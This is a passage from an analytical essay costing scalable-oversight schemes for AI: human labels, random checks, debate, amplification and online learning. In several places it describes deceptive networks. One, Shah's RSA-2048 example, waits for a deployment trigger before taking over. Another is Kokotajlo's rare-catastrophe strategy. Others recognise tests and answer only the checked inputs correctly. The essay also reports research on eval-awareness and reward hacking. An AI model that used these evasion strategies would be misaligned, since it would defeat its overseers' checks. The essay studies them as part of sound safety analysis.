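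Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people whether a network had identified a dog's breed correctly. People who saw only the network's answer and its confidence were right 62 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 57 percent when people also saw either one kind of heatmap, showing which parts of the picture had mattered to the network, or three similar photographs of the breed. These results are a reason not to assume that more information makes a better label, though a note reading "pointed ears" might work better than a heatmap, which has no words.

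### When an annotation is wrong

Suppose the network contains a snow detector that is annotated "husky". This does no harm on D, since every husky there stands on snow. On D*, the detector doesn't activate for a husky on grass, so a labeller who trusts the annotation writes "not a husky". The third network then learns this mistake, and collecting more test labels in the same way only repeats it.

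The scheme has two defences. The first is that judgements on D expose notes whose errors affect those photographs. If a note reads "pointed ears" but the neuron responds to boats, people who rely on it will mislabel dogs in D. The snow detector passes that test, so catching it depends on the second defence, the judgement of plausibility. Barnes hopes people would notice that a husky detector takes input from snow but not from ears, tail or coat, and would reject the design. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gave volunteers a similar task, using wolves on snow as the example. They looked at the picture fragments that most strongly activated each feature and marked the features that had nothing to do with the animal.

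Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that checking one note on one neuron this way, against a full set of images with three crowdworkers per image, costs about 600 dollars. For a network with 2,000 annotated neurons, that is 1.2 million dollars, four times what the shorter labels save. They reduced the cost to about 4 dollars per note, mainly by showing people the images most likely to be informative and then correcting for the uneven selection. At that price, checking all 2,000 notes would cost 8,000 dollars. But the search keeps changing the network, and repeating the check in all 20 rounds would cost 160,000 dollars, a little over half of the saving.

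The crowdworkers were wrong about 13 percent of the time, so most of their marks for a rare feature would be wrong. If 10 photographs in 1,000 show a husky, one worker would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Some neurons may also have no correct note. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, or to graphical patterns that have no name.

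The search could also learn to produce notes that merely look right. In the OpenAI experiment, the summarizing model copied whole sentences from its source, and labellers preferred its summaries of online posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. People who check notes by looking for sensible words such as "ears" and "coat" would reward a network that has those words in the right places, regardless of what its neurons detect.

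With dogs, a labeller can at least look at the photograph and overrule a bad note. Barnes doubts that people could do the same for something like protein folding, where the notes might be all they understand. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, she described the extreme case, a z that consists only of an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. It would fit D perfectly and let people label each input with almost no effort. But the test labels would then be the network's guesses about D*, so people have to judge such a z implausible enough for the search to reject it.

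## Random checks in place of training labels

In every budget so far, people supply test labels so that a network can learn from them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested another use for their time in a July 2020 reply to Christiano. Once z* exists, a person with access to it can work out the right answer to any input in D*, and so can check any answer a network gives. Hubinger called this property verifiability and thought it was what made Christiano's proposal special. If the organisers choose at random which answers to check, the results show how well the network does on average across D*, whatever data it trained on.

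Hubinger did not fully accept Christiano's emphasis on IID training, because a network might pursue a goal that depends only on the inputs it receives in deployment and not on those in training. Hubinger also argued that even IID training relies on the network's prior. Any training set could have come from distributions in which a given new input is as common or as rare as one likes. Only a prior makes some of these distributions more credible than others, so a harmful prior could do damage even when training is IID.

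Hubinger claimed only that random checks reveal average performance. He still wanted worst-case guarantees, but he considered a strong guarantee about the average a big win because amplification alone doesn't provide one. In amplification, the ideal answer either takes too much computation to produce or depends on the model being tested, so people have no independent standard for judging the model's answers.

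### Confirming an answer instead of producing one

Hubinger argued that checking an answer should never be much harder than producing a label, because the checker can always work out an answer and compare it with the network's. Checking may be much easier if the checker can judge the network's answer directly. For example, a labeller who has to name a dog's breed may compare several entries in the instruction book, while a checker who sees the answer "husky" can start with the entry for huskies. In forecasting, the network could also output a justification, such as the passages of z* that its forecast is based on, and the checker would confirm that the forecast follows from them. Hubinger expected methods such as amplification or debate to produce these justifications.

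Nobody appears to have timed such checks with a text like z*, but as a rough guide, verifying a piece of work in the *MRMR* and *ORCA* projects took 40 to 75 percent as long as producing it.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* studies a similar question about whole models, namely whether checking a model from an untrusted supplier can take much less data or computing time than learning an equally good one. The buyer wants to know that the model is close to the best of its kind, which also depends on the other models the supplier could have offered. Random checks have an easier task because they measure only how often one particular network agrees with people who use z*, and not whether another network would agree more often.

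### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked how verifiability differed from using a validation set, the labelled examples that developers keep out of training to test a network.

His example was a network that forecasts COVID cases. D holds the daily counts for the last 14 days, D* covers the next 14, and z* is a formula for exponential growth. The network follows the formula unless someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that the company RSA published as a challenge to codebreakers. If someone has, the network forecasts a billion cases so that people hide in their houses while it takes over the world. The network uses the factoring as a sign that training ended long ago. Hubinger replied that checking forecasts at random leaves a deceptive network much less freedom than trusting them because the data look IID. But every check made before someone factors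 the number would pass, so the checks would have to continue for as long as the network is in use.

Hubinger accepted that checking random answers amounts to having a validation set, and added that the checks work even if the training data differ noticeably from D*. Shah agreed but saw no need for new jargon. He described the procedure as randomly splitting the deployment inputs into some to check and some to use, then applying the IID guarantee from the first group to the second.

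They did agree that drawing the training and validation inputs from the same pool makes the network capable, because training then teaches it what the validation set tests. They also agreed that the network is safer to use when the validation and deployment inputs share a pool, because the validation results then apply to deployment.

For example, suppose a network learned the snow rule from D, and one photograph in ten in D* shows a husky on grass. The chance that 30 random checks include at least one such husky is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. At 10 minutes each, the checks take five hours and cost 250 dollars. A validation set drawn from D would never reveal the problem, however large. But the 30 checks would not train the network to recognise huskies. Random checks can replace training labels only if the network already does well on D*. If it doesn't, the organisers can learn that from the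 checks.

Hubinger saw another advantage over an ordinary validation set, which is that the checker may look at the network's answer and its justification. Shah objected that this assumes a claim is true whenever a person finds it convincing. Hubinger shared the concern but noted that debate relies on a very similar assumption. He suggested training the network through debates about what a person with access to all of z would answer, then holding full debates on randomly chosen inputs during deployment.

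The email experiment by Bogani and colleagues gives Shah's doubt some support, because people who saw only the network's answer accepted 45 percent of its mistakes. If checkers did the same but never rejected a correct answer, a network that was wrong on 5 percent of inputs would appear to be wrong on only 2.75 percent. More checks would not correct this underestimate. The organisers could have people answer a tenth of the inputs before they see the network's answer. These blind checks would take as long as labelling, but they would show how many mistakes the quicker checks miss.

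### How many checks to buy

Hoeffding's inequality gave an absurdly large number of training labels because training can choose among so many functions. Checks measure a single function that training has already chosen. The term ln |H| becomes ln 1, which is zero, and the condition shrinks to

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Measuring accuracy to within two percentage points (ε = 0.02) with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) therefore takes 4,611 checks, whatever N is. This number is conservative because it holds for any level of accuracy. The approximation that pollsters use gives 2,401, or 456 if the network is right about 95 percent of the time. Narrowing the margin to one point takes four times as many checks.

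The calculation also assumes that nobody used the checks to choose the network. If the organisers test 100 networks on the same inputs and deploy the best, |H| is 100, and they need about 10,400 checks to keep the two-point margin. If they retrain the network on the mistakes they find, they need new checks to test the retrained network.

At 10 minutes and 8.33 dollars each, 4,600 checks cost 38,333 dollars, or 3.8 cents per input across a million inputs. If a check takes 40 percent as long as a label, the checks cost 15,333 dollars, or 1.5 cents per input. Organisers who buy both the checks and the 5,000 training labels would spend 5.7 to 8 cents per input, compared with 4.2 cents for the labels alone. They would save money only if the checks replaced most of the training labels.

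### Failures too rare for a sample

If the network fails on a share p of D*, the chance of seeing no failures in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if all 4,600 checks pass, the organisers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.065 percent, or 650 bad answers in a million.

| Checks | Cost at $8.33 each | Margin of error for accuracy | Upper limit on failure rate if all pass | Chance of catching one bad answer in a million |
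|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $833 | 13.6 points | 3% | 0.01% |
| 4,600 | $38,333 | 2 points | 0.065% | 0.46% |
| 100,000 | $833,333 | 0.4 points | 0.003% | 10% |

If a million answers include a single bad one, people would have to check 950,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. At 10 minutes each, that would cost 7.9 million dollars, nearly as much as labelling everything by hand.

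The table also assumes that checkers make no mistakes. If they wrongly reject 1 percent of good answers, 4,600 checks produce about 46 false alarms, and someone has to recheck each one to rule out a bad answer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader of Christiano's post, described a network that could take advantage of these odds. Suppose it trains on n human answers and then answers N = 10n more questions from the same pool. It can't tell training from deployment, so it gives a catastrophic answer to any question with probability 1/N. The chance that it gets through training without one is

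(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/N) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 90 percent.

The chance of at least one catastrophic answer in deployment is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 percent.

With 5,000 labels and a million deployment inputs, the odds are even better for the network. It gets through training 99.5 percent of the time, and the risk in deployment is still 63 percent. Adding 4,600 random checks lowers the chance that it goes unnoticed only to 99 percent. This strategy is hard to catch because there are so few labels relative to inputs, which is also why the scheme is affordable.

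Hubinger and Christiano both agreed with Kokotajlo that random sampling guarantees the right behaviour only in the limit of unlimited data. Christiano proposed handling the rare failures this allows with separate methods, several of which he had reviewed in 2018. In adversarial training, an opponent searches for inputs that make the network fail disastrously, and the network is trained on them. In formal verification, researchers try to prove that no such input exists. In transparency research, they examine the inside of the network for signs of how it might fail. Adversarial training, at least, needs someone who can recognise a disastrous answer, and a person with z* may be able to do that on D*.

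Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has worked on estimating the probability of failures that nobody has found. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a detector that can recognise a catastrophic output but is impractical to run on every output, much like a person with z*. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and researchers find a feature inside the network that causes each one. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs and the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. Even an imprecise estimate can be useful, because a network that deliberately causes harm would do so far more often than one that could only do it by accident. But in ARC's experiments, these methods had not outperformed importance sampling,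 which draws risky inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for this. ARC has since set out a plan to train models until their estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small.

Another approach is to train models to prove each answer correct to a checking algorithm, as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, proposes. Average accuracy guarantees nothing about any particular input, but if the algorithm is sound, a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing on any input. A sound algorithm that was also fast could check all million answers instead of a sample. Shah doubted that human checkers are sound, meaning that whatever convinces them is true. But somebody has to write the algorithm, and there is no obvious formal test for whether a forecast follows from a few pages of assumptions.

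### Networks that recognise a test

Kokotajlo's network runs at least some risk of failing a check. Shah pointed out that checking fails if the network can predict which answers people will verify. Such a network could answer those correctly and all the others wrongly, and no number of checks would reveal this. Hubinger thought that true randomness would not be hard to get.

By 2026, researchers had good evidence that models can often recognise artificial tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than that company's older models. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results show that models can make this distinction, but not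 whether they usually do so unprompted.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's models showed far less awareness of being tested when given real users' messages than in traditional safety tests. With real messages, the models showed this awareness about as often as in live use.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research where models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

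When behaviour does change, it can change in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but stating a purpose for the test moved performance in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was the true one.

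In a small experiment, a similar announcement made Anthropic's Fable 5.2 look better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task measured behaviour. The rates for the earlier Fable 5.1 were 57 and 53 percent. Peralice called the results very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. Still, since some tests make models look worse and others may make them look better, evaluators can't apply a standard correction to test scores.

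Checks drawn from live inputs largely avoid the problem. The organisers pick some of the network's answers at random after it has given them. Nothing in an input can reveal whether someone will check the answer, because nobody has decided yet. The network may still misclassify a real input as a test and behave unusually well, but it will do so just as often on the inputs that nobody checks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument about tests in general. If the tasks in a test match those in deployment, they should arouse suspicion equally often in both, and the results remain reasonably representative.

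Replaying real inputs comes close to this but can still mislead. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They usually predicted the new model's rates of misbehavior to within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, apparently in large part because the replay did not fully reproduce the live system. At the higher rate, 4,600 random checks of live answers would find 1.6 cases on average, and about one time in five they would find none.

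Live checks come too late to prevent harm if users act on the answers immediately. To prevent it, organisers would have to hold back a random sample of answers until someone had checked them, and the users waiting for those answers would face a delay. Privacy can also limit what people may check. Williams and colleagues used only conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A random sample of the remaining conversations supports no guarantee about the excluded ones.

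## Labels made with AI assistance through amplification or debate

The prices so far assume that a person can find the relevant part of z in about ten minutes. That is realistic for an instruction book on dog breeds, but not for the library that Christiano wanted to allow. With a library, the labeller needs AI systems to search z, and the price of a label gains a second term:

cost per label = minutes × wage per minute + tokens × price per token.

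Tokens are the pieces of text, about three quarters of an English word on average, that language models process and AI companies charge for.

### One forecast, two debaters

Suppose z is a library about epidemics, and the question is how likely cases of a new disease are to pass 10,000 by June. Two copies of an AI system search the library. One forecasts 80 percent and quotes a passage on how fast the disease spreads in crowded housing. The other forecasts 30 percent and quotes a chapter about a similar outbreak that faded as the weather warmed. The first copy replies with a table from the same chapter, which shows that the outbreak faded only where most people were already immune. The judge reads the arguments and the three quotations, decides that the first forecast is better supported, and records 80 percent as the test label.

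The judge assumes the quoted passages are true and doesn't read the rest of the library. If judging takes ten minutes and the debaters process 100,000 tokens at a hypothetical price of 1 dollar per million, each label costs 8.33 dollars in wages and 10 cents in computation. At that rate, 5,000 labels cost 42,167 dollars, only 500 dollars more than labels made without AI help.

That price does not include training the debaters. Barnes told Filan that a transcript is convincing only if one assumes the opponent would have challenged any false claim. If the second debater overlooked a chapter that refutes the table, the judge cannot tell. The organisers can therefore trust the labels only after training the debaters to win debates.

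In amplification, the labeller would instead ask AI assistants to look up in z how fast the disease spreads, how many people are immune, and so on. Each round of training the assistants needs new human answers and adds a level of sub-questions. Ten rounds of 5,000 answers at 8.33 dollars each cost 416,667 dollars in wages. Labelling without assistants would cost much more. If every question splits into three, ten levels contain 29,524 questions, and at ten minutes per question, human answers would cost 246,000 dollars for one label.

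Barnes expected real systems to look more like amplification than debate, and believed Christiano did too. She studied debate partly because it is easier to try out with people. Acting out a tree of 30 sub-questions takes 30 people, but a debate takes only two debaters and a judge.

### What debaters would have to do without z

Some knowledge is hard to defend in a debate. Barnes's example is a debater who has found that arguments from energy solve physics problems more reliably than arguments from forces. The debater's only evidence for this is a record of success on the training data.

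In principle, a debate can settle how often the rule worked in D by repeatedly halving the data. One debater states how often the rule worked in each half. The opponent picks a half where the figure is false, the first debater splits that half again, and they continue until they reach a single example that the judge can check. With a billion examples, this takes 30 halvings, so the judge has little to do. But the debaters need correct figures for every part of D, and Barnes pointed out that reasonably efficient systems would not have kept them. Such systems would have to go through the data again whenever a question like this came up.

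If D contains a trillion tokens, reading it once costs 1 million dollars at the invented price. Barnes proposes reading the data once and storing what is learned from it in z, where debaters can look it up in every later debate. A debate can then end either in a step of reasoning the judge can follow or in a passage of z.

Assuming a single pass over D is optimistic, because the search for z* has to compare many candidates. The table assumes that the search scores 20 candidates on all of D. It also assumes that 5,000 labels are used for a million inputs, and it leaves out wages.

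| Computation | Reread D for every label | Look up z for every label |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | none | $20 million |
| One label | $1 million | 10 cents |
| 5,000 labels | $5 billion | $500 |
| Total per deployment input | $5,000 | $20 |

On these figures, z pays for itself after 20 labels. It is still expensive at 20 dollars per input, far more than the 43 cents of setup wages in the budget for dog photographs.

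The comparison also somewhat understates how well debate can work without z. Debaters could test a single rule on a random sample of D, because 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the rule's success rate to within about one percentage point. But they would need all of D to discover which rules the data support, or to judge a rule that matters only in rare cases.

In the comments on her post, Barnes wrote that organisers who use debate or amplification without z have three options when an answer depends on a large data set. They can go through the data again, refuse to trust the answer, or hope that it is right. She regarded the first two as limits on what the system can do and the third as a safety problem.

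### Replacing the judge and skipping the debate

Training debaters could take far more debates than people can afford to judge. If training took 100,000 debates, judging them all at 8.33 dollars each would cost 833,333 dollars. Barnes's first way to save money is to train a reward model, a network that predicts the judges' decisions, and let it judge most of the debates. If 5,000 human decisions were enough to train it, the judges' wages would fall to 41,667 dollars. She argued that judging a short part of a transcript is much easier to imitate than answering the original question. People would still have to judge some new debates as the debaters improved.

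Her second saving is to stop holding debates once training is over. The organisers ask a trained debater a question as if a debate will follow, and it gives the kind of answer it could defend. This takes no human time. A million answers at 10 cents each would cost 100,000 dollars, so it would still be cheaper to collect 5,000 for 500 dollars and distil them into a faster network. But a debater that learned to detect when no debate would follow could answer differently, which is a reason to hold full debates on random inputs, as Hubinger suggested.

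Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested something close to both savings in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the only judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the true answers. These figures measure the solution before it is criticised, so the benefit of debate carried over to answers given without a debate.

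This training used no human judgements, but it took more computation. The judge model gave eight verdicts on each solution, half of each training batch went to the critic, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because the judge favoured long critiques and the critic otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. A reward model trained on human decisions could have similar weaknesses.

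A shorter exchange may be enough when a debate is only needed to produce a label. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI judges decide whether answers to programming and logic problems were correct. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they saw only the debater's defence of its answer. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the answer less often when there was a critic.

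### How many human judgements the theory requires

Several theorems set limits on how much a judge has to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers an argument of T steps, some of which depend on human judgement. One debater writes out the whole argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements does not grow with T. At one minute per step and 50 dollars an hour, checking all of a 10,000-step argument would cost 8,333 dollars, while checking one step would cost 83 cents.

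People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning excludes a study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent objects, raters examine the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to the prediction.

The number of ratings now grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on small changes in the raters' probabilities. The number is still independent of T if K is. With the constants in the published protocol, an objection requires about 20 million ratings even when K is 1, because the raters' probability has to be accurate to within a sixth of a percentage point. These constants were presumably chosen to make the proof work and could be much smaller in practice. Estimating the share of raters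 to within five points takes only about 400 ratings, or 333 dollars at a minute each, but the theorem would not cover an estimate this rough.

The protocol also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement on every step, and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument. It needs people's judgements only during training. In deployment, the organisers still run the debate but accept the first debater's answer unless the second one objects. This is more cautious than Barnes's second saving, but running the second debater adds computation for each answer.

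In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must read. For a calculation made of s elementary logical operations, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. For a billion operations, that is 33 bits, most of which give the location of the alleged error. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a question with an exact mathematical definition. It also doesn't cover how long a person would need to understand what the bits mean.

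Debaters with limited computing power face the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that neither side can find the false part. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A debater who claims the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factors. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. Barnes thought that confusing claims about physics could have the same effect, and said the problem made debate much less powerful than she and her colleagues had hoped.

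The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making the debater write out every step, which takes a lot of computation for a long argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into q smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability looks wrong and splits it further. After d levels, the debate reaches a question simple enough for a human to judge. If one of 100 claims is false and nobody can find it, the estimator can give each a 1 percent chance of being false, and the prover cannot show that any of these estimates is far off.

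A person judges only the question at the end, but the argument must be stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, and this must hold at every level. In the paper's example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion that most studies do has ρ = 4. If an argument depends on every detail being exactly right, the estimator can defeat it even when it is true. This outcome is deliberate, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

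The debaters' computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η², where n is the length of the question and η is the error allowed in the debaters' payoffs. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two smaller claims per level and about a billion for ten. η must also shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1) to guarantee correct answers. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this makes 1/η² about 17 million times as large as it would be with ρ = 1. In this protocol, the computation could easily cost more than the wages it saves. The main theorem took its present form recently, when a version dated July 2026 corrected an error in the definition of stability.

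Debate may not need a second AI system if the answer would stay the same despite some mistakes. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single AI system proves to a judge that it followed a procedure correctly, and the judge checks only some of the human judgements involved. If changing any 1 percent of those judgements would leave the result the same, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks, however many judgements the procedure contains. This version assumes that the AI system has limited computing power. No such method can work for every procedure, because the result may depend on every judgement being right.

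### What judges achieved in a few minutes

The closest experiment to a debate over z is *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). People debated questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had the full text, as they would have z, and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

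The judges saw an average of 3.5 percent of each story, or about 970 characters. A session was about 1,000 words long, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The reading alone would cost 3.33 dollars at 50 dollars an hour, but the judges also wrote questions and comments. Reading the whole story would have taken about 20 minutes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff also typically spend four minutes on each case when they review default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who never responded.

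If z were a library, judges would have to see far less than 3.5 percent of the text. At 100 million tokens, 3.5 percent would be 3.5 million tokens, which would take several weeks to read. The reduction in reading depends on whether debaters can still settle a question by quoting a few hundred words when z is thousands of times as long as a short story, and this experiment did not test that.

The debates with the best results also relied on skilled human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. When GPT-4 debated instead, judges were right 78 percent of the time, about the same as the 80 percent with a single GPT-4 adviser. GPT-4 gave much less evidence and often repeated quotations. Newer models may do better. A debate can also be too short to help. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave judges 60 seconds, and later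 90 seconds for some questions. A single round of arguments did not help them, and lack of reading time did not seem to be the main reason.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debate was at most 600 words long, which takes under two and a half minutes to read and costs about 2 dollars in wages. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while advice from a single system did not help.

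Labels that are wrong 42 percent of the time would be poor value even if they were cheap. Having several judges vote, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65 percent, but meant paying several judges for each label. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85 percent confidence raised accuracy to 75 percent, in a sample that included judges who went on to discuss the debate in groups. Only 28 percent of judgements were that confident, so each label kept would require between three and four debates. The labels kept would also not be a random sample of D*, because most would concern questions that judges found easy.

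Carro and colleagues found no comparable benefit for most AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop was not statistically significant. Replacing people with a general-purpose AI judge would therefore be risky. A reward model trained on human decisions might do better, but it would at best match human accuracy.

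### Whether the assistants have to extrapolate

AI help could also defeat the purpose of the scheme. jon_crescent, a reader of Christiano's post, noted that the assistants are also networks. If they learned to help people with questions from D and then help with questions from D*, the labels on D* depend on the extrapolation from D to D* that z was supposed to replace. A short z avoids this problem because a person can apply it unaided.

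As with f, Christiano wanted separate assistants for D and D*, or one set trained on both. People would then have to answer questions from D* in every round of amplification, starting with the simplest assistants. In the ten-round example, separate assistants would double the wages to $833,333. Training one set on both might require fewer answers, but people would still have to answer some questions from D*.

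jon_crescent asked why amplification needs z at all if it starts afresh on D*. Christiano replied that the scheme has to match an ordinary network, which has learned from D, so the assistants must learn from D too. jon_crescent then suggested letting them consult D directly, since assistants that can search a huge z could also search a huge data set. Christiano answered that they would still have to work out what to conclude from D, at least as well as ordinary training does and without introducing new safety problems. jon_crescent found this compelling but not decisive, and thought that z had a clear advantage only if it was much smaller than D. The work of learning from D would then be shared among all later questions, as in Barnes's argument.

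Christiano expected z* to be smaller than D. A trained network's weights already contain whatever it learned from D, and the scheme only has to compete with that network, so he came to expect z* to be about as large as the weights. When he wrote the post, he had imagined a much larger z* that no one would ever write out in full. A second network would produce any part of it on request, such as the millionth word. He moved away from this idea partly because of the obfuscated arguments problem.

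He was not sure that the second network would have to extrapolate. Even if some part of z matters only for questions in D*, examining it during training would help the system that judges the plausibility of z, because unnecessary material makes z less plausible. The second network would then be trained to produce every part of z before being used on D*. jon_crescent accepted this, but the worry about the assistants remained, since they still have to apply z to new questions.

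A z* the size of a network's weights would still be very long. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up as much storage as about 3 billion words of plain text. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person about 100 years of full-time work. Christiano temporarily set this difficulty aside and assumed that people have plenty of time to study z. He expected that once this version of the scheme worked, adapting it to people with limited time would be straightforward. He thought the harder problem was expressing what a network has learned in a form that people can reason with at all, and that this might be the original problem in another form.

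## Continued labelling while the inputs keep changing

The budgets so far are based on a fixed pool D*, which one random sample can represent indefinitely. In real use, people start sending new kinds of photographs, and they ask about new diseases in questions unlike any in the sample. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a year, and a batch of 5,000 test labels stays representative for only a month. Each batch then covers 83,333 inputs, and labelling wages rise from 4.2 cents to 50 cents per input.

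The organisers can label a small share of the inputs as they arrive, instead of labelling whole batches, and keep retraining the network. The cost then depends on how small that share can be.

### A coin toss for each decision

Christiano proposed something similar before he wrote about learning the prior. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he described a system that consults a person about each decision with a small probability, say 0.001 percent. Even when it consults the person, it acts on its own prediction of what they would say, so the person can think for hours and answer long after the decision.

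At that rate, a million decisions need about ten labels, which cost 83 dollars. Christiano saw two reasons to keep asking people at least occasionally. People who are never asked forget how to do the job, though he thought one person could stay in practice by overseeing thousands of machines. The system also needs examples of the person's judgement. A system with a good general understanding of people might need very few, while a weaker one would have to ask regularly.

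In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the system makes its decisions before inputs are randomly chosen for labelling, as with random checks of live answers. The labelled inputs therefore resemble the unlabelled ones that arrive at the same time, but they can still differ from later inputs. When the inputs change, the network may do badly until it has enough new labels, so the organisers must be able to tolerate its mistakes until then.

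### Christiano's low-stakes bound

In 2021, Christiano gave a precise description of settings where they can. A setting is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Suppose a system receives T inputs one after another. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost if the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay before new data take effect, counted in decisions, so that the model answering input t + k has trained on everything up to input t. Christiano's goal is that the system should lose no more than

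O(ρk√T)

in total, compared with an equally capable model that does what people want. The O allows for a constant factor.

The average loss per decision is then ρk/√T, which falls as T grows. If ρ is 10 dollars, k is 100 and the constant is 1, the total loss over the first million decisions is at most 1 million dollars, or 1 dollar per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the total can reach 10 million dollars, or 10 cents per decision.

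Since no decision can lose more than ρ, the bound is uninformative until T exceeds k². A system that handles 1,000 inputs an hour and waits a day for expert labels has a k of 24,000, so the bound would be uninformative for the first 576 million inputs, or 66 years. In theory, the organisers can do better by running k copies of the learner and giving each copy every kth input. Each copy then receives the label for one input before its next input arrives. It handles T/k inputs, so the total loss is at most about k × ρ√(T/k), which equals ρ√(kT). This bound becomes informative after k inputs, or one day in the example.

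Christiano compares the two models one decision at a time. The loss at each step is the difference between what a good answer would have achieved and what the actual answer achieves, assuming that every later decision is good. These differences add up exactly to the total loss. The system therefore has to do well only on the inputs it receives, and it trains on those same inputs. This is a standard problem called online learning, and the extra loss is called regret.

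A simple case shows where √T comes from. Suppose the learner chooses among M fixed rules for answering yes-or-no questions. It starts by trusting them all equally and then reduces its trust in each rule that makes a mistake, at a speed set by a learning rate η. As Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) explain in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, the learner can expect to make at most

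ln M / η + ηT / 8

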